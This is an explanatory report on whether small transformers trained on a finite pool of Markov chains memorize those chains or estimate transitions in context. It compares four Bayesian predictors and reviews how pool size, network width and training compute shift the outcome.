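# Memorizing a finite set of Markov chains versus estimating transitions in context

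## What is the task, and why does the number of training chains matter?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to adapt its predictions to its input while its weights stay fixed. For example, a language model may continue an unfamiliar pattern after a few examples. This ability is hard to study in large language models because nobody can list all the patterns in their training data. When such a model continues a pattern correctly, it may have inferred the pattern from the input or memorized it during training. Researchers therefore also train very small networks on artificial data, where they know every rule that generates the sequences.

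One experiment of this kind uses Markov chains, a simple type of random process. The experimenter fixes a pool of chains, generates each training sequence from one of them, and trains a small transformer to predict each next state. The network can predict by retrieval, storing the pool's chains in its weights and using the sequence to identify which one generated it. It can also predict by estimation, counting how often each state follows each other state in the current sequence. Retrieval works only for chains in the pool, while estimation also works for chains outside it. Which method the network learns depends heavily on the number of chains in the pool, K.

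### Markov chains

A Markov chain moves at random among a fixed set of states, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Take a chain with two states, A and B. From A it stays at A with probability 0.9 and moves to B with probability 0.1. From B it goes to either state with probability 0.5. The transition matrix collects these numbers, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state:

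$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.1\\ 0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Over a long run, the chain spends a stable share of its time in each state. These shares form the stationary distribution π, which satisfies π = πT. In the example, they are 5/6 for A and 1/6 for B, since the chain then moves from A to B (5/6 × 0.1) as often as from B to A (1/6 × 0.5).

Two sets of counts summarize a sequence. Unigram statistics record how often each state occurs, and they approach the stationary distribution as the sequence grows. Bigram statistics record how often each state follows each other state, and they approach the rows of the transition matrix. Bigram statistics carry more information. For example, a process that chose A with probability 5/6 regardless of its current state would have the same stationary distribution as the chain above but different transition probabilities.

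### Scoring a prediction

At each position, the network outputs a probability for each of the C possible next states. The cross-entropy loss at that position is −log q, where q is the probability the network gave to the state that occurred. The average loss cannot fall to zero because the chain is random. With ten states, a uniform guess has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A predictor that knew the transition matrix exactly would still have an average loss of roughly 1.9 nats on a typical chain from these experiments, so the network can improve on a uniform guess by at most about 0.4 nats.

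The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence removes this unavoidable part. For two distributions p and q it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j},$$

which is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the model predicts 0.5 and 0.5, the cross-entropy averages 0.693 nats, the chain's own randomness accounts for 0.325, and the divergence is the remaining 0.368. The order matters: with the model's distribution in first place the result is 0.511.

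### A two-layer transformer

The network is a two-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind current language models. In a typical version, described by Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, the network turns each state of the sequence into a vector of 64 numbers. The vectors then pass through four blocks in the order attention, MLP, attention, MLP, and each block adds its output to the vector it received. The running sum at each position, called the residual stream, gives later blocks access to what earlier blocks computed. Finally, a linear map converts the 64 numbers into ten scores, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

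Only attention moves information between positions. It computes three vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at position n and the key at position i, together with the distance between the two positions, gives a score s. The attention weights follow from the scores:

$$A_{ni}=\frac{e^{s_{ni}}}{\sum_{j\le n}e^{s_{nj}}}$$

The output at position n is a weighted sum of the values at positions up to n, so the network has no access to the state it must predict. If the weights are equal, the output is the average of those values, which is one way to obtain state frequencies. If one weight dominates, the output is essentially a copy of the value at a single position, such as the previous one.

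The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a feed-forward network with one hidden layer of 256 units. It acts on each position separately and can combine the gathered information nonlinearly. With these dimensions, the whole transformer has about 91,000 trainable weights.

### How the training data arise

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, introduced the data procedure, and Gibson and colleagues follow it with small changes:

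1. Draw K transition matrices, usually with C = 10 states. Each row is an independent draw from the Dirichlet(1) distribution, under which every possible list of ten probabilities is equally likely.
2. Freeze these matrices. They are the pool, and they stay the same throughout training.
3. For each training sequence, pick one matrix from the pool at random. The network gets no label that identifies it.
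4. Draw the first state from that matrix's stationary distribution, then run the chain until the sequence has L states.
5. Compute the network's prediction at every position, average the losses over positions and over a batch of 128 sequences, and adjust the weights to lower the average.
6. Return to step 3 and generate new sequences.

The sequence length L is 512 for Park and colleagues and typically 256 for Gibson and colleagues. Gibson and colleagues select each chain in the pool with equal probability. Park and colleagues drew unequal probabilities at random and report that the exact values had no interesting effect. Their pools ranged from 4 to 2,048 chains. Gibson and colleagues used pools of 8 to 1,024 chains and included each smaller pool in the larger ones, so that comparisons across sizes would not rest on unrelated sets of chains. Park and colleagues use N for the pool size, while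 Gibson and colleagues use it for the sequence length.

### Memorizing chains without repeated sequences

A standard run in the setup of Park and colleagues uses about 13.8 million sequences over 107,978 training steps. With ten states and 512 positions, there are 10^512 possible sequences, so almost certainly no sequence will appear twice, and storing whole sequences does not help the network.

The transition matrices, however, are reused many times. In a pool of four, each matrix generates around 3.5 million of the training sequences, and even in a pool of 2,048, each generates about 6,700. Every sequence from a given matrix is a noisy sample of the same 90 free probabilities (ten rows of ten, each row summing to one), and the noise averages out over many updates. The network can therefore memorize the chain that generated the sequences.

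The network also has a reason to memorize the chains, because the loss counts every position, including early ones where the sequence contains few transitions to count. At position 50 the current state has occurred about five times on average, which is too few to estimate ten probabilities well. A network that can already tell which pool chain it is seeing can use far more accurate probabilities stored in its weights. Gibson and colleagues point out that identifying a chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating its transitions to the same accuracy.

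Memorizing the chains requires storage that grows with the size of the pool. Eight chains have 720 free probabilities in total, and 1,024 chains have about 92,000, which is roughly the number of weights in the network. This comparison is crude, since a network need not use one weight per probability, but it illustrates why a larger pool is harder to memorize.

Park and colleagues looked for the stored matrices directly. They converted the output weights of each neuron in the last MLP into a next-state distribution, then searched for the neurons whose distributions were closest to the rows of a pool matrix. For small pools, they could rebuild the matrices this way. A search through many neurons will turn up some resemblance by chance, so they also ran it on an untrained network and on matrices absent from training. They call this evidence preliminary.

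### Tests on pool chains and on new chains

Because every sequence is new, a test on the training data would be of little use, so the experimenters compare two kinds of chain instead. One test uses new sequences from chains in the pool. The other uses sequences from new chains, whose matrices are drawn from the same Dirichlet distribution. The papers call these tests in-distribution and out-of-distribution, respectively. The second name can mislead, because the new chains come from the same distribution as the pool chains and differ only in that they were not used in training.

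To score a network on one chain, Park and colleagues generate sequences of 400 states that end in each of the ten states in turn. The ten predictions form the rows of an implied transition matrix T̂. They compare it with the true matrix T* by

$$\sum_i \pi^*_i\sum_j \hat T_{ij}\log\frac{\hat T_{ij}}{T^*_{ij}},$$

where the weights π* come from the true chain's stationary distribution, so errors on common states count for more. They repeat the procedure 30 times and average. The model's distribution stands first in this formula. The excess of the cross-entropy loss over its floor has the true distribution first, so the two measures tend to move together without being equal.

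A network that only counts transitions in the current sequence has the same expected error on pool chains and new chains, because counting does not depend on the pool. If a network's error is lower on pool chains, its weights hold information about those particular chains. A very small pool may contain unusually easy chains by luck, but that would not account for a large gap. Stored chains are also poor substitutes for a new one. Park and colleagues found that as the number of states grows, the stored matrix nearest to a new chain becomes a worse guess than the plain average of all the matrices.

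The absence of a gap proves less than its presence, because a network that ignored the order of the states and predicted from their frequencies would do equally badly on pool chains and new chains. Good estimation requires both a small gap and a low error.

### From regression tasks to a pool of chains

Researchers had earlier varied the number of training tasks in linear regression. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on lists of up to 16 pairs (x, y), where y = w·x plus noise. Each list used one hidden vector w, usually of eight numbers, from a fixed set of M vectors. They credit Kirsch and colleagues with a related result on a toy classification task. An advantage of regression is that the best possible predictors are known formulas.

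If w must be one of the M training vectors, the best prediction uses a weighted average of them, where the weight of each vector depends on how well it fits the pairs so far:

$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w^{(i)}}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}},\qquad E_i=\sum_j\bigl(y_j-w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\bigr)^2$$

Here σ² is the noise variance. This is the regression version of retrieval. If w is instead drawn from the Gaussian distribution that the training vectors came from, the best method is ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients. It does not use the training vectors, so it corresponds to estimation.

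With up to about 64 training vectors, the transformer's error closely tracked that of the stored-vector formula, and the network did poorly on new vectors. With more vectors, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then kept M fixed and raised the number of training sequences per vector. The extra training brought the network closer to ridge regression when M was above a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 (16,384 and 32,768), but moved it further away for the larger values of M below that threshold. For a smaller network, the threshold lay between 2^11 and 2^12. The threshold also rose roughly in proportion to the dimension of w and fell under stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

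This result is odd because the stored-vector formula has the lowest achievable training loss at every finite M, yet above the threshold the network settled on a method that does slightly worse on its own training data. Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had too many vectors to store and kept a blurred copy of them. They tuned a blurred version of the stored-vector formula to do as well as possible on new vectors, and the transformer still beat it. To check for undertraining, they extended the smaller network's runs from 500,000 to 2 million steps. The threshold stayed where it was, although they grant that no finite run can settle the matter. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a later theoretical paper, shows a similar contrast in its dynamics. The test loss rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100, while the training loss falls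 in both cases.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) brought Markov chains into this line of work in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They drew a new transition matrix for every training sequence, mostly with two or three states, and trained two-layer transformers with attention but no MLPs. The networks first made uniform predictions, then predicted from the state frequencies in the sequence, and then switched quickly to using its bigram statistics. Because every sequence came from a new chain, the networks had no fixed set of chains to memorize as an alternative to estimating transitions in context.

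Park and colleagues combined the two designs by drawing the Markov chains from a finite pool. After 839 training steps, which is within the first one percent of a full run, their networks with small pools predicted well on pool chains and poorly on new ones. The error on new chains fell slowly as the pool grew to 64 chains and then dropped abruptly. Beyond 64, the error was almost the same on new chains and pool chains, and the error on pool chains had risen only slightly. With 128 chains, the error on new chains dropped at around 600 steps and later began to rise.

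## What are the four ways to predict the next state?

The four predictors are the unigram and bigram versions of retrieval and estimation, which differ in the statistics they take from the sequence. Park et al. and Gibson et al. write each predictor as an explicit formula, so one can compute its output for a given sequence without training a network, then compare that output with a trained network's. The formulas describe only the outputs, not the circuits inside a network that produce them.

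### One formula behind all four

Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the states so far and let $i=s_n$ be the current state. A predictor that knew the transition matrix T would give the next state j the probability $T_{ij}$. Since T is unknown, a Bayesian predictor averages $T_{ij}$ over all the matrices that could have produced the sequence and weights each one by its probability given the sequence:

$$\hat p(j)=\int T_{ij}\,P(T\mid s_1,\dots,s_n)\,dT,\qquad P(T\mid s_1,\dots,s_n)\propto P(s_1,\dots,s_n\mid T)\,P(T)$$

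$P(T)$ is the prior, the probability of each matrix before any state has appeared. The likelihood $P(s_1,\dots,s_n\mid T)$ is the probability of the sequence if $T$ is the matrix that generated it. The posterior $P(T\mid s_1,\dots,s_n)$ is the probability of each matrix given the sequence, and it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

Retrieval and estimation use different priors. Retrieval divides the prior probability among the K matrices in the pool and gives every other matrix zero. Estimation spreads it over all possible matrices according to the Dirichlet distribution that the pool came from. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) calls these the memorizing prior and the generalizing prior. Park and colleagues point out that both methods are Bayesian, although their word for estimation, "inference", can suggest that only estimation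 is. They say that estimation just has a more relaxed prior, one that contains the distribution of the matrices but no particular matrix.

The prior determines which predictor is best on which sequences. Feder and Urbanke (2026) state in *Learning Source Structure* that if the sources come from the prior, no predictor that sees the same states has a lower expected log loss than the Bayesian one. The extra loss of any other predictor equals the average KL divergence from the Bayesian prediction to its own. Retrieval with the full bigram likelihood is therefore best on training sequences, whose matrices all come from the pool, and bigram estimation is best on sequences from new chains. The unigram versions ignore the order of the states and do worse on average in both cases.

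### Retrieval

With a finite pool the integral becomes a sum over the stored matrices $T^{(1)},\dots,T^{(K)}$:

$$\hat p(j)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,T^{(k)}_{ij},\qquad w_k=\frac{p_k\,\ell_k}{\sum_{r=1}^{K}p_r\,\ell_r}$$

Here $p_k$ is the prior probability of chain k, usually 1/K, $\ell_k$ is its likelihood and $w_k$ is its posterior probability. The prediction is a weighted average of the K stored rows for the current state. The two versions of retrieval differ only in the likelihood:

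$$\ell_k^{\text{unigram}}=\prod_{m=1}^{n}\pi^{(k)}_{s_m},\qquad \ell_k^{\text{bigram}}=\prod_{m=2}^{n}T^{(k)}_{s_{m-1}s_m}$$

Unigram retrieval compares the state frequencies in the sequence with each chain's stationary distribution $\pi^{(k)}$. It treats the states as independent draws, which they are not, so it can give a high weight to the wrong chain. Bigram retrieval multiplies each chain's probabilities for the transitions that occurred.

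Despite its name, unigram retrieval depends on the current state. It uses state frequencies only to weight the stored chains, then predicts from their transition rows, as bigram retrieval does. Park and colleagues also tried two variants that identify a chain and then predict from its stationary distribution, without using the current state. They dropped both because neither contributed much when they fitted a mixture of predictors to trained networks.

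The exact probability of a sequence also includes a factor $\pi^{(k)}_{s_1}$ for the first state. Gibson and colleagues include this factor, while Aswadi and colleagues omit it because they take the first state as given. The factor hardly matters in a sequence of several hundred states, but it can reverse the conclusion in a very short one.

If the sequence comes from a pool chain and is long enough, that chain's weight approaches one under either likelihood, so both versions predict with the true transition row. Bigram retrieval does this with a shorter sequence.

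### Estimation

Under the Dirichlet(1) prior the rows of the matrix are independent, so only transitions out of state i carry information about row i. Let $m_{ij}$ be the number of transitions from i to j so far and $m_i$ their total over all j. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives the short derivation. A Dirichlet prior combined with observed counts yields another Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters are the old ones plus the counts. The posterior for row i is thus Dirichlet$(1+m_{i1},\dots,1+m_{iC})$, and its mean is the bigram estimation formula:

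$$\hat p(j)=\frac{m_{ij}+1}{m_i+C}=\frac{C}{m_i+C}\cdot\frac1C+\frac{m_i}{m_i+C}\cdot\frac{m_{ij}}{m_i}$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of a uniform guess, 1/C, and the observed frequency, $m_{ij}/m_i$. With ten states, the uniform guess has two thirds of the weight after five earlier visits to the current state and a tenth after 90. The added one in the numerator follows from the prior. It also keeps the loss finite, whereas raw frequencies would give probability zero to any transition that had not yet occurred and make the loss infinite as soon as it did.

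Unigram estimation predicts from the state frequencies alone. If state j has occurred $n_j$ times among n states, Park and colleagues use the raw frequency and Gibson and colleagues a smoothed one:

$$\hat p(j)=\frac{n_j}{n}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat p(j)=\frac{n_j+1}{n+C}$$

Neither expression contains the current state i. The smoothed version is only approximately Bayesian. Its proper prior would be the distribution of stationary distributions that random transition matrices produce, but this has no known formula, so Gibson and colleagues use a Dirichlet(1) distribution instead. A rough calculation for this report gives a stationary probability in these ten-state chains a standard deviation of about 0.03, compared with 0.09 under Dirichlet(1). A Dirichlet distribution with a parameter near 10 would match the true spread better. The mismatch matters mainly in short sequences, where the prior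 still affects the prediction.

Counting triples of states predicts the next state no better than counting pairs. As Aswadi and colleagues explain, two sequences with the same first state and the same transition counts are equally probable under any distribution of Markov chains, so longer patterns add no evidence about the matrix. Gibson and colleagues reach the same conclusion for long sequences by minimizing the expected loss of a predictor that sees the last two states. The solution depends only on the last state. They also show that in long sequences bigram estimation never has a higher loss than unigram estimation. The two losses are equal only when every row of the matrix equals the stationary distribution, so that the current state does not influence the next.

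### A worked example

Take a pool of two chains with states A and B and equal prior probabilities:

$$T^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.6\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The stationary distributions are (0.75, 0.25) for the first chain and (0.25, 0.75) for the second. The sequence so far is AABAAAB, so the current state is B. The sequence contains five A's and two B's. Its six transitions are three from A to A, two from A to B and one from B to A.

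For unigram retrieval, each A is three times as probable under chain 1 as under chain 2, and each B is one third as probable. The likelihood ratio is 3⁵/3² = 27, so chain 1 has posterior probability 27/28, or 0.964. The predicted probability that A comes next is 0.964 × 0.3 + 0.036 × 0.2 = 0.296.

Bigram retrieval uses the transitions instead. Leaving out the factor for the first state, the likelihoods are

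$$\ell_1=0.9^3\times0.1^2\times0.3=0.002187,\qquad \ell_2=0.4^3\times0.6^2\times0.2=0.004608.$$

Chain 1 is now less probable than chain 2, with a posterior probability of 0.322, because each of the two moves from A to B is six times as probable under chain 2 as under chain 1. The predicted probability of A is 0.322 × 0.3 + 0.678 × 0.2 = 0.232.

The estimation formulas use counts from the sequence instead of the two matrices. Unigram estimation gives A a probability equal to its raw frequency, 5/7 = 0.714. Bigram estimation gives A a probability of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 0.667, because the only completed transition out of B led to A.

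| Predictor | Park and colleagues | Gibson and colleagues | Probability of chain 1 | Chance that A comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | Uni-Ret | 1-Mem | 0.964 | 0.296 |
| Bigram retrieval | Bi-Ret | 2-Mem | 0.322 | 0.232 |
| Unigram estimation | Uni-Inf | 1-Gen | – | 0.714 |
| Bigram estimation | Bi-Inf | 2-Gen | – | 0.667 |

If the sequence came from the pool, the true chance of A is 0.3 or 0.2, and both retrieval predictors are close to it, even though they give the most weight to different chains. Bigram estimation is far off because it has only one relevant observation. Retrieval can lose this advantage on a new chain because it always returns a weighted average of stored values, here between 0.2 and 0.3. If a new chain moved from B to A with probability 0.9, retrieval would stay far from that figure however long the context, while bigram estimation would approach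 it as visits to B accumulated.

Reordering the states can change the bigram predictions without changing the unigram ones. The sequence AAAAABB has the same five A's and two B's and also ends in B, so both unigram predictions stay the same. The transitions are now four from A to A, one from A to B and one from B to B. Bigram retrieval assigns chain 1 a probability of 0.789 and predicts A with probability 0.279, while bigram estimation predicts A with probability 1/3. The sequence AAABAAB has the same first state and transition counts as the original, so all four predictions stay the same.

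Two of the figures depend on conventions. If bigram retrieval included the factor for the first state, which is 0.75 for chain 1 and 0.25 for chain 2, it would give chain 1 a probability of 0.587 instead of 0.322, and the chance of A would rise to 0.259. If unigram estimation used the smoothing of Gibson and colleagues, it would give 6/9, or 0.667, the same output as bigram estimation. More generally, Aswadi and colleagues note that a next-state prediction depends only on the posterior mean, so different beliefs about the chain can produce the same output, and one matching prediction is not enough to establish which prior a trained network acts on.

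### The cost of learning the chain from context

Identifying a stored chain incurs less extra loss than estimating its transitions, and the difference can be calculated in nats. Feder and Urbanke use the term regret for a predictor's expected extra loss compared with one that knows the source. Summed over a sequence, regret is the total extra loss from having to learn the source from the context. The figures below for bigram retrieval and bigram estimation are this report's own calculations, not results from the papers.

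For bigram retrieval with equal priors, take the first state as given. The product of its successive predictions is the average of the likelihoods over the pool:

$$\prod_{m=2}^{n}\hat p(s_m)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell_k\;\ge\;\frac1K\,\ell_{k^*}$$

Here k* is the chain that generated the sequence. The inequality holds because the sum contains $\ell_{k^*}$ and no negative terms. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into the total loss:

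$$\text{total loss of retrieval}\;\le\;\text{total loss with the true chain}+\ln K$$

Having to identify the chain therefore adds at most ln K nats to the total log loss, however long the sequence is. This bound is 2.1 nats for 8 chains, 4.9 for 128 and 6.9 for 1,024. Spread over 256 predictions, the bound for 1,024 chains is 0.027 nats per prediction. With unequal priors, the bound for chain k becomes $-\ln p_k$, which averages to no more than ln K over the prior. Unigram retrieval has no such guarantee, because its likelihood is not the true probability of the sequence.

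For bigram estimation, consider a single row. Suppose the chain has visited state i m times before, and write $m_j$ for the number of those visits that led to state j. Under the Dirichlet(1) prior, all lists of counts that sum to m are equally likely. Averaged over these lists, the expected extra loss at the next visit is

$$r(m)=\ln(m+C)-\frac{1}{m+C}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j}(m_j+1)\ln(m_j+1)\Bigr]-(H_C-1),$$

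where $H_C=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1C$. The first two terms are the expected loss of the add-one formula. The last term is the average randomness of a row, 1.929 nats for ten states. At the first visit the extra loss is ln 10 − 1.929 = 0.374 nats. It falls to 0.259 after five visits, 0.199 after ten and 0.118 after 25.

In 256 steps, a ten-state chain visits each state 25.6 times on average. Summing r(m) over that many visits gives 5.1 nats per row, or 51 for the ten rows. Real chains visit some states more often than others, which lowers the total slightly, to around 50 nats, or 0.2 nats per prediction.

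On sequences of this length, bigram estimation therefore loses roughly half of the 0.37 nats by which a predictor that knew the chain would beat a uniform guess. Bigram retrieval from 1,024 chains loses at most 7 percent. The size of the pool hardly affects this comparison, because the bound on retrieval's total extra loss would not reach 50 nats until the pool held about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, chains. Pools of a few thousand chains are far too small for an ideal predictor to stop benefiting from retrieval. If a network trained on such a pool estimates instead, the explanation must be what it can store or how it learns.

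Feder and Urbanke measured a small version of this difference in trained networks. They trained one two-layer transformer on tosses of coins whose chance of heads was either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins whose chance of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When they tested both on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower, close to the 2.290 bits given by the corresponding Bayesian formulas. The difference is about this size because identifying which of two coins is being tossed adds at most 1 bit to the loss, while learning a bias of 0.2 from a uniform prior adds about 3.3 bits over 256 tosses. A coin has one unknown number and a ten-state chain has 90, so the difference grows from about 1.6 nats (2.3 bits) to more than 40 nats.

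### How the four losses change with pool size and sequence length

Gibson and colleagues computed the losses of the four ideal predictors on training sequences. With sequences of 256 states, they found that the loss of unigram retrieval rises as the pool grows, while the other three losses stay fairly stable over a broad range of pool sizes. The stability of bigram retrieval is consistent with the bound above, which increases by only 0.019 nats per prediction between 8 and 1,024 chains. The estimation formulas do not involve the pool.

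Unigram retrieval suffers because state frequencies are weak evidence. A rough calculation (own arithmetic) for two random ten-state chains gives an average of 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 nats of evidence for the true chain per transition, but only about 0.09 nats per state in the unigram comparison, because the stationary distributions of such chains are all close to uniform. A larger pool contains more chains with nearly the same state frequencies, and 256 states are often too few to tell them apart.

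As a result, unigram retrieval has a lower loss than bigram estimation in small pools, but a higher one once the pool size K is large enough. The loss of bigram estimation stays roughly 0.2 nats above the minimum as K grows. For ideal predictors, the order from lowest loss to highest is always bigram retrieval, bigram estimation, unigram estimation. Gibson and colleagues add that a real network with limited capacity could reverse the first two in a large pool.

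They also fixed the pool at 128 chains and varied the length, this time scoring only the last prediction. Bigram retrieval nearly reaches its best performance at around 100 states and unigram retrieval at around 1,000. This tenfold difference agrees with the ratio of 0.9 to 0.09 nats per step. Bigram estimation improves much more slowly and becomes comparable to bigram retrieval only at around 10,000 states. That is also plausible, because the extra loss r(m) is approximately (C − 1)/(2m) after many visits, and at 10,000 states each row has had about 1,000 visits, which leaves 0.0045 nats.

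Unigram estimation has the highest loss throughout, and longer sequences help it little. Even with the exact stationary distribution, its loss stays about 0.33 nats above the minimum (own arithmetic), because nearly everything predictable in these chains is in the transitions.

Gibson and colleagues also report a crossing between unigram retrieval and bigram estimation as sequence length changes, and they associate short sequences with identifying the chain and long ones with estimating its statistics. Their figures for 128 chains do not fit that summary well. Unigram retrieval nearly reaches the true transition probabilities by 1,000 states, while bigram estimation needs ten times as many, so unigram retrieval must be ahead between those lengths. The association they report with pool size is more reliable.

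### Why more context makes retrieval worse on new chains

On a pool chain, every additional state helps retrieval because it concentrates the weights on the right matrix. On a new chain the weights also concentrate, but Park and colleagues found that the predictions of both retrieval formulas get worse as they do. With more context, retrieval picks the closest stored matrix more reliably, but that matrix is a poor guess at the new chain's transition matrix.

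For example, suppose the pool holds two coins, with chances of heads of 0.9 and 0.1, and the new coin is fair. Before the first toss, the weights are equal and the prediction is 0.5, which is correct. After 100 tosses with 53 heads, the likelihood ratio is 9⁵³/9⁴⁷ = 9⁶, or about 530,000 to one in favour of the first coin, and the prediction is almost 0.9. The average of the two coins would still be the best guess, but the prior contains only the individual coins, so Bayes' rule concentrates the weight on whichever fits slightly better.

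For Markov chains, the corresponding starting point is the average of all pool matrices, which is close to a uniform guess when the pool is large. Its expected KL divergence from a new ten-state row is 0.374 nats, the same as for a first visit above. For a randomly chosen stored row, the expected divergence is 0.9 nats. These figures (own arithmetic) take the true distribution as the first argument of the KL divergence. In the opposite order, which Park and colleagues use to score networks, they are 0.53 and 0.9 nats.

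Retrieval does better than a random choice because it can search the whole pool for the best match. Park and colleagues compared that match with the average by drawing new matrices and measuring their KL divergence from the nearest member of a large set and from the mean of the distribution, using 30 random seeds. As the number of states increased, the divergence from the nearest member grew quickly and soon exceeded the divergence from the mean, which rose only moderately. Changing the number of matrices in the set had a mild effect.

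The expected divergences for a single row show the same pattern. As the number of states grows from two to ten, the divergence from the mean rises from 0.19 to 0.37 nats, and it never exceeds 0.42 for any number of states. The divergence from a random stored row is 1 − 1/C, which rises from 0.5 towards 1. A larger pool can offset this only by containing an unusually close matrix. That is likely with two states, because a matrix has only two free probabilities and a few hundred matrices cover the possibilities densely. With ten states, all 90 free probabilities must be near the right values at once, and a pool of 2,048 matrices covers that space very sparsely.

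Unigram retrieval should do even worse on a new chain. With enough context, it settles on the stored chain with the most similar state frequencies, but chains with similar frequencies can have very different transitions. Its error should therefore approach that of a stored matrix chosen almost at random, which is about 0.9 nats in ten-state chains, more than twice the error of the uniform guess it started from.

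## What shifts the boundaries between the methods?

The pool size at which a network starts to estimate transitions depends on the network's design and on the chains. Park and colleagues' standard two-layer network, with a width of 64 numbers per position, uses bigram estimation once the pool holds about 64 ten-state chains. The researchers then changed one feature at a time and looked for the smallest pool at which the network still came to rely mainly on bigram estimation at some point in training.

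| Change to the standard setup | Smallest pool with bigram estimation |
|---|---|
| None | 64 |
| Width 256 | 1,024 |
| MLP hidden layer of 16 units instead of 256 | 32 |
| MLP hidden layer of 1,024 units | more than 64 |
| Learned position vectors | 256 |
| Two states instead of ten | almost never, up to 2,048 |

They tested pool sizes only at powers of two, so these figures are accurate to about a factor of two. A phase is a range of pool sizes and training times in which one of the four predictors matches the network's output best. Networks with one attention head went through much the same phases as networks with 16, although Park and colleagues had expected a single head to give sharper transitions. Batches of 64 or 256 sequences gave the same results as the usual 128.

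### Width and hidden units

A network of width 256 has about 16 times as many weights as one of width 64, and it needed a pool 16 times as large for bigram estimation. The match may be a coincidence, since the pool sizes were coarsely spaced. Park and colleagues conclude that a wider network learns retrieval sooner, which leaves less opportunity for estimation to take over. They see no reason why a wider network should be unable to estimate.

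Widening the network enlarges every part of it, so the effect can't be attributed to any one part. Changing the size of the MLPs is a more specific test. With only 16 hidden units in the MLPs, retrieval was much weaker and a pool of 32 chains was enough for bigram estimation. With 1,024 hidden units, a network trained on 64 chains never reached bigram estimation. Both results fit the idea that the MLPs hold the memorized matrices, which was the reason for varying their size.

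### Does a network need a minimum size to estimate?

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (Lepage, Mary and Picard, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about size. It reports that a network must exceed a certain width to estimate transitions at all. Its networks also have two layers, with one attention head per layer, but most other settings differ.

| | Park and colleagues | Lepage and colleagues |
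|---|---|---|
| States per chain | 10 | 30 |
| Distribution of each row | Dirichlet(1) | Dirichlet(0.1) |
| Widths | 32 to 256 | 8 to 512 |
| Pool sizes | 4 to 2,048 | 1 to 10,000 |
| Sequence length | 512 | 1,000 |
| Sequences per batch | 128 | 500 |
| Training at each width | equal compute, about 108,000 steps at width 64 | 10,000 steps |

The Dirichlet(0.1) distribution produces sparse rows, in which three or four of the 30 possible next states typically have most of the probability. Lepage and colleagues averaged five runs for each combination of width and pool size and measured the loss on new chains over the last 20 predictions. With small pools, the networks memorized the training chains and did badly on new ones, especially the wide networks. With large pools, wide networks switched abruptly to estimation. Networks up to width 32 neither memorized nor estimated, and their loss stagnated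 on both pool chains and new chains, which Lepage and colleagues attribute to a lack of capacity.

Park and colleagues had found a similar size threshold in their networks after 10,000 training steps, but then argued against it. Larger networks learn more per step, so stopping every network at the same step can make small ones look incapable when they are only slower. Park and colleagues therefore gave each network the same compute, 10^16 floating-point operations, estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of states processed. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so a network of width 32 gets about 430,000 steps and one of width 256 about 6,700 (own arithmetic). With equal compute, the size threshold disappeared. Smaller networks developed bigram estimation more readily, and larger ones needed larger pools to develop it.

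Park and colleagues suggest that the same confound explains why Kirsch and colleagues earlier reported that in-context learning requires a large enough model. They infer this from their own Markov-chain results and did not repeat the earlier experiment with equal compute.

Both Markov-chain papers find that wide networks memorize more when the pool is small. They disagree about whether a narrow network trained on a large pool can estimate transitions in context. For this comparison, Lepage and colleagues trained every network for the same number of steps, a design that Park and colleagues criticize. A flat loss after 10,000 steps does not show that a network has reached its limit. Edelman and colleagues had seen networks predict from state frequencies for a while and then switch suddenly to bigram statistics. The narrow networks of Lepage and colleagues spread their attention almost uniformly,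 as one would expect before that switch.

There may also be a real minimum width, because the chains of Gibson and colleagues have three times as many states as those of Park and colleagues. In the estimation circuit that Gibson and colleagues describe, each position holds the current state and the previous one in separate directions of the residual stream. This takes about 60 directions for 30 states, so a network of width 32 would have to let some of them overlap. Ten states take only about 20 directions, so even the narrowest network of Park and colleagues had enough room. The equal-compute result of Park and colleagues therefore does not rule out a minimum width that grows with the number of states.

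So the papers do not contradict each other, but neither settles whether narrow networks can estimate transitions in 30-state chains. Training the narrow networks for longer would help answer this question. A network of width 32 would need about 40,000 steps to match the compute of one of width 64, and about 2.6 million to match one of width 512 (own arithmetic).

Park and colleagues gave three sizes of pretrained Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) sequences of digits generated by ten-state Markov chains. With a prompt that did not mention Markov chains, the models' errors fell between those of unigram and bigram estimation, and the larger models did better. The models had no known pool of chains to memorize, so the test measures how size affects estimation but not how it affects the choice between estimation and retrieval.

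### The number of states

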